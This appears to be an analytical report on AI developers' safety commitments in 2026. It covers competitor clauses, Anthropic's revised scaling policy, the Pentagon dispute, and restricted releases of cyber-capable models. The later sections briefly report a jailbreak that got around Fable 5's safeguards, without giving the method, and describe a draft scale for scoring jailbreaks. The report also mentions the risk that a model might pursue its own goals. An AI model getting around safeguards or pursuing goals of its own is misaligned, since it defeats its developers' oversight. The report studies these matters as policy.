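The companies matched each other more clearly earlier, when they wrote similar rules. Those rules then led them to take similar steps at about the same time without negotiating, and because each accepted a comparable burden, none fell far behind. Restraint should work this way in an assurance game, where each player prefers to hold back as long as the others do. But all three companies could manage the safeguards and had them ready. The episode doesn't show what any of them would do if a safeguard took a year to build and a rival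 was not waiting.

### Clauses about competitors

By then, all three companies' policies included provisions about rivals' conduct. Anthropic's first version, in 2023, had only a narrow exception. Williams and Freund describe how the company widened it a year later. The table compares the two versions with Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies.

| Policy | What would trigger the clause | What the company could then do | Conditions it accepted |
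|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | The emergency itself, and AI had to be useful in the defence |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Make the case to the US government for regulation |
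| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others in the field do not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own | Unspecified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully adding to overall risk, and stay more protective |

The two clauses differ in how easily outsiders can check whether they apply. OpenAI wrote that if a rival released such a system, "we may adjust our requirements". A release is public, so outsiders can see whether the condition might apply, although OpenAI alone decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, which outsiders could hardly check because it is a forecast about another company's unreleased models.

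Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest. Adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" (quoted in *All the labs AI safety plans*). Google DeepMind does not specify how many organisations would have to adopt them, or how similar the protocols would have to be. According to the same comparison, Google's first version presented the company as a leader that would act first and hope others followed, whereas the 2025 version often only recommends security measures for the industry as a whole. There is some sense in tying security to what other companies do. If five companies have models that can help make a weapon, and four of them protect the weights poorly, a thief will go to one of the four. Excellent security at the fifth then gives the public little protection relative to what the company spends on it.

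### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. The original policy had said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The rewritten policy, version 3.0, dropped this language.

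The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping the ASL-3 safeguards. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models used only inside the company, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. The more demanding measures became recommendations for the industry. They include security strong enough to stop a capable government from stealing the weights, and a "strong argument" that a very advanced model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

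The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The old policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This was a written explanation of how Anthropic had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own goals. On 10 February, in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest model had not reached this point but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold, leaving only a much higher one for AI research. Reaching the old threshold would not have forced a pause, because the safeguards it required were already in place, and Anthropic had just voluntarily published a report on the same risk. But with the threshold removed, the company never had to decide whether a model had crossed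 it.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on all developers, so if one pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently expressed a similar concern.

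In 2023, Anthropic had also expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Neither expectation was met. The models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The US government had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness and growth.

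Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

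Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company that judges its own models under such a rule may come to see ambiguous results as reassuring.

#### What critics said

Much of the anger was about trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast", although the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way. Earlier, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term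 Benefit* had complained that the company's presentation was misleading because the text never strictly required a pause.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The post's LessWrong version reproduces a remark in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI development, claimed to have called the policy empty all along. A reader there asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

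Williams and Freund object that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not have the same effect. They add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that required little sacrifice, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

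Even so, they came to see the revision more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. That is a fair defence of the new text, but it also makes the old text less valuable as evidence. If informed observers did not expect Anthropic to pause, competitors probably didn't either, and the promise could have done little to reassure them.

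The collective-action argument was just as valid in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the 2024 clause already allowed it to respond to careless rivals. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others move ahead without strong protections, had not yet occurred. The differences since 2023 were that governments had not followed and that the thresholds with expensive requirements were now close.

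The reversal also shows that the penalty for breaking such a promise can be small. Anthropic lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely, but its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the following quarter.

### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it remained free to pause in situations the policy did not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but does not commit it to doing so. Another April amendment strengthened outside checks. It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board, to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

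Other changes redefined thresholds. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. Previously, a model had to be able to "significantly help" a capable team; now it has to be able to substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to making such a weapon. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. In the July version, one way to reach it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. A large speedup from AI does not meet this test if other factors slow progress by as much.

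*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had reached this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model did not seem to have met the threshold. The statements can both be true, since the first is about a trend and the second about a single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner writes that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned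 towards thinking that the company had not crossed it then.

The 2025 policy required a higher level of safeguards for a dramatic acceleration of this kind, but Anthropic had never fully defined them. The company would have had to build them, pause, or use its competitor clause. Under the new policy, it has to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models more systematically for bad behaviour, and submit its reports on all this to outside review, but it does not automatically have to pause.

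The declaration gives some support to the argument about incentives, because Anthropic admitted reaching a threshold once the admission no longer threatened its business. The company may also have had a legal motive, since companies selling shares have to tell investors about important risks. Either way, an honest warning is useful, but it protects people less if the company carries on much as before.

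The non-binding goals have had some effect too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met a goal it had set in February, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards and compared the results with those of outsiders paid to look for such flaws. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident it could do this. But it chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal didn't require it to slow down.

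### A step towards cooperation, or a way out?

A safety promise that depends on what rivals do can still be effective. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each developer scores 3 a round if both take care and 1 if both race, both can keep taking care because if one races, the other will soon race too. A competitor clause could work the same way if both sides can monitor it.

Much depends on where each company starts. If two developers both begin with care and loosen only if the other races, neither ever has a reason to loosen, and both get 3 in every round. If both begin by racing and promise to become careful as soon as the other does, neither ever sees the other being careful, so both get 1 indefinitely, even though both offers are sincere. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic moved roughly from the first approach to the second in 2026. It used to start from strong safeguards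 and allow itself to weaken them, and now it starts from weaker ones and offers to strengthen them. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because Anthropic still keeps its ASL-3 safeguards whatever anyone else does.

When one developer starts out careful and the other starts out racing, the outcome depends on how quickly the careful one loosens its safeguards. If it waits a round, the other sees its care and matches it, and both get a payoff of 3 from then on. If it loosens at once, the two can keep swapping places, each responding to the other's last move. The checks that OpenAI promised to make before adjusting its safeguards could provide this kind of delay. They also make it less likely that a mistake leads companies to loosen one after another in response. But OpenAI did not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improved, so the clause can only lower standards.

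Anthropic's 2026 policy does contain promises in the other direction. An appendix on competitors covers three situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their level of safety, and will delay until it does.
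- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar expense, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The second promise is a real conditional commitment and goes further than the OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses quoted above, but it covers only the easy cases. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where one serious competitor is careless, or merely secretive, which is also the situation it gave as its reason for changing the policy. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so the promises to delay had little practical force before November 2026. Since Anthropic based its declaration on future models, it is unclear whether the promises apply now.

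AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked developers' safety practices, recommended conditional commitments for measures that are burdensome and ineffective when one company takes them alone. It said a company should also explain how it could be assured that the others will act. Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" about its competitors but admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Without a way to get that information, even a sincere company could go years without having to keep its promise.

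As written, the clauses mostly give companies ways out of their commitments. Each company decides for itself whether its rivals have fallen short, and faces no fixed penalty if it is wrong. The clauses are also poor evidence that the companies are in an assurance game, where each would be careful if the others were, because a developer that would race whatever its rivals did would also gladly adopt a clause that lets it race. A more cooperative clause would keep strong safeguards in place by default, let an outsider judge whether a rival had fallen short, and require the company to restore its safeguards once the rival caught up.

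## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026 and OpenAI's contract

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to lift its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. OpenAI signed an agreement covering the Pentagon's classified networks on the day the deadline expired.

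### From a usage policy to a blacklist

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build AI prototypes, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always excluded the two disputed uses, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so Anthropic didn't invent these limits for publicity.

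In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and make it available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. At the meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. The government might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

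Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's terms in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to mass surveillance even where it is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually be vital to national defence, but objected to them for now because current models were too unreliable to control them. Anthropic offered to help make them more reliable, or to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

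Earlier that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officials also objected to a company having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them for permission to make an exception to either limit. Some critics of the military's AI deals share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that companies should not make decisions in warfare that are the responsibility of states (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

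On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. The Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude, while the Treasury and other civilian agencies cut off access within days.

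On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. The email is hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and it suggests that Anthropic might have accepted a compromise on wording.

### What OpenAI signed

The Pentagon started working on an alternative with OpenAI as its talks with Anthropic deteriorated, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Intercept obtained a document indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract on 6 February, three weeks before the deadline. However, OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the contract text released with the document was only a draft. On 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic, then announced OpenAI's deal a few hours later, according to Fortune (2026).

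The next day, OpenAI published some of the contract's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The company amended the surveillance terms on 2 March.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | No blanket permission for lawful uses | "All lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety protocols |
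| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | The model may not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules |
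| Enforcement | By contract only | By contract, and through a cloud service with safeguards that OpenAI runs and cleared OpenAI staff involved |

The weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's limit. It applies only where the law or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the published text gives a date only for a directive on testing autonomous weapons, not for the words about human control. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. The cloud-only limit would stop the Pentagon from installing the model on a drone, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected to it.

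The amendment brought OpenAI's surveillance terms closer to Anthropic's. It bans deliberate tracking of Americans through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", the practice Amodei had described four days before. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement. The ban still covers only intentional surveillance and includes the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so its strength depends partly on how government lawyers interpret that wording.

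OpenAI may have been better able than Anthropic to enforce its limits. OpenAI says its system lets it verify independently that nobody crosses them. The district court found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was in use. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

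Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for that. The contract that Biddle's outlet obtained through a lawsuit has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. Another document from the lawsuit called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed contract but later retracted that. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the language. In a leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge.

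### Support from rivals' employees

On 26 February, more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, jointly filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They filed another in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation. It also asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company and try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic.

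Their employers accepted the work. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The Decoder presumed that the other seven had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. The government has not released Google's contract for classified networks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the employees' letter influenced it. By July, employees who wanted AI development to slow down were petitioning the government.

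The employees' support shows that many people at rival companies shared Anthropic's concerns, and that some were willing to say so publicly. It is weaker evidence of what those companies would do. OpenAI gave up very little by opposing the designation, and could do so while still taking the business.

### Courts and contracts at the end of 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The judge called the broad measures "illegal and baseless" but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

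The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the designation under the second law, which Congress passed in 2018. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive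 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon work. In September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But White House officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in April, and news reports around that time said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

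Anthropic had warned the courts that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Its total revenue nevertheless overtook OpenAI's in the quarter after the designation, though it might have grown even faster without the dispute. The company could afford to refuse, but it did not know that in February, when it faced a threat to its business with every company that supplied the military.

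### Did the refusal achieve anything?

One interpretation is that OpenAI took the business and made the refusal pointless. OpenAI gave the Pentagon permission for "all lawful purposes" on the day the Pentagon's deadline expired, and the Pentagon had more suppliers by May. Hegseth had told Anthropic in advance that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Refusing let Anthropic keep its own model out of uses it opposed, but the Pentagon could still buy a similar model elsewhere.

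The other interpretation is that Anthropic's refusal set limits that OpenAI then had to adopt, at least in words. The best evidence is the change OpenAI made between 28 February and 2 March. Its first text did not mention purchased data. After critics questioned whether the deal protected civil liberties, Altman went back to Michael, and the Pentagon accepted an explicit ban. Without Anthropic's public refusal, few people would have looked for that gap. The Pentagon also had a reason to compromise, since a second public failure would have left it short of leading developers.

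The refusal probably had less influence on the rest of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says several developers already shared its limits, so OpenAI might have asked for some version of them anyway. The weapons clause mostly restates existing rules. If the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance, as Parnell said, it gave up little by agreeing to a ban.

Both interpretations are partly right. The refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, but it very likely led to stricter written limits on surveillance. It is much less certain how far those limits restrain the Pentagon in practice. OpenAI matched part of Anthropic's position while taking over its business, so a rival's adoption of similar safety language is not by itself evidence that the rival is willing to sacrifice anything.

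### A customer that could punish refusal

The case differs from ordinary competition because the customer applying the pressure was the government. Any customer can take its business elsewhere, but the government can also order federal agencies to stop using a product or threaten criminal consequences.

Such a customer can turn an assurance game between the companies into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game described earlier, being careful would mean refusing the Pentagon's terms, and racing would mean accepting them. Suppose the government imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any company that refuses. If the rival refuses, refusing yields 1.5 instead of 3, and accepting still yields 2. If the rival accepts, refusing yields −1.5 instead of 0, and accepting still yields 1. Accepting is now better whatever the rival does, even though both companies would prefer joint refusal to joint acceptance.

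The government might not be able to punish every leading developer at once, because it needs at least one of them. If the penalty falls only on a company that refuses alone, joint refusal still has a payoff of 3 and remains possible. But to refuse, each company would have to be more than 71% confident that its rival would refuse too, compared with 50% without the penalty. Antitrust law would also make it risky for companies to build that confidence by agreeing to refuse together.

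OpenAI's decision to sign is therefore little evidence of whether it would match a rival's restraint if no government were punishing restraint. The dispute also concerned how one customer could use finished models. A company might restrict such use and still refuse to slow the development of new models, as Anthropic's two decisions in the same week of February suggest. The evidence about Anthropic is stronger, because it knowingly risked a large part of its business to keep two limits. But any agreement among American developers to slow down would face the same difficulty if their government wanted them to go faster and would punish those that didn't.

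## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It was a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

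Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair software before attackers had anything similar. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic's rival Google. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

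Anthropic hoped to release other models of this class eventually. It first wanted safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous output, and it planned to try them on a less capable model. OpenAI had shared the withheld GPT-2 only for research, but Anthropic was putting a withheld model to practical use. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote the same day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

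### How large the jump was

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound powerful, but outsiders could check how powerful it was much better than they could check Anthropic's reasons for holding back the first Claude. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and found a step up over earlier frontier models, with significant gains in simulated multi-step cyberattacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

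Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the fullest review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

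Epoch AI explains why some people had thought the two models were equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Other tests were so easy for both models that they could not show a difference.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away a great deal of usage, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code.

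The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI still thinks the model saves defenders time, because it generally raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

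The clearest advance was therefore in exploiting flaws. This strengthens the case for withholding the model, because attackers can't do without a working exploit. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, and an exploit helps them only by proving that a flaw is real.

### What OpenAI and Google withheld

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered vetted security companies and researchers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic. It describes an access programme that had started in February and was now expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI disagreed with keeping access narrow, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

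OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later that month, with safeguards against misuse. On 7 May it gave a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that this version was meant to allow more security work, not to be much more capable. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that tests at the time suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

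Google followed on 21 July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cheap model specialised in finding and repairing flaws, which it reserved for governments and trusted partners. Popa and Flynn (2026) gave reasons close to Anthropic's in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*. They wrote that attackers could use the technology too, and that early access would give defenders a head start. They did not cite Anthropic's example either. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google published no selection criteria, price or date for a general release.

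By September, Google had more than 650 partners in a programme called Fairwind, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Participants must give access only to their own security staff and protect their accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication.

| Date in 2026 | Model withheld from the public | Who got access | What the public could use |
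|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Just over 50 organisations at first | Anthropic's earlier models |
| 14 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | GPT-5.4 |
| 7 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5 |
| 21 July | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Google's other general models |

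OpenAI and Google gave up much less than Anthropic. They withheld specialised versions while selling the general models to everyone. Anthropic withheld its best model altogether, even from customers who wanted it for work unrelated to security, and neither rival voluntarily did the same.

The companies all restricted who could use their most permissive tools for security work, but they seem to have acted in parallel more than in response to one another. OpenAI had started before Anthropic's announcement, which may at most have sped it up. Google is a more plausible case of influence, since it was a Glasswing partner and had inside knowledge of the scheme.

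### Fable 5 and the export order

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two versions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the version for trusted Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. Anthropic's arrangement now resembled OpenAI's, with a guarded model for everyone and a permissive version for vetted defenders.

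Fable 5 was available for three days. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. At least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down.

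That afternoon the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It announced the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic therefore withdrew the models in response to a legal order, after informal pressure had failed.

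Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, had seen the Amazon report through Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. A person familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point, but nearly all of it comes from the company or from people it briefed.

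The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government more access to future models before release, along with computing power for testing them.

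Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it or learn it

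If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first of these. Any agreement to withdraw unsafe models would need some scale like this, because every known safeguard sometimes fails, and a rival could otherwise demand a withdrawal over a trivial failure. Alaga and Schuett similarly worried that companies might trigger pauses dishonestly, although there is no evidence that Amazon did so.

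Anthropic kept the two versions separate after the dispute ended. In October, it expanded the programme through which security professionals could apply for models with fewer blocks, including Mythos 5.1. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had withheld the whole model for two months, but it was still restricting the dangerous abilities seven months after the first announcement.

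### The government becomes a gatekeeper

The government began to intervene before the export order. In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to about 120. It cited security and limited computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But by June, several hundred organisations had access, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

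On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme under which companies could show the government powerful new models for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

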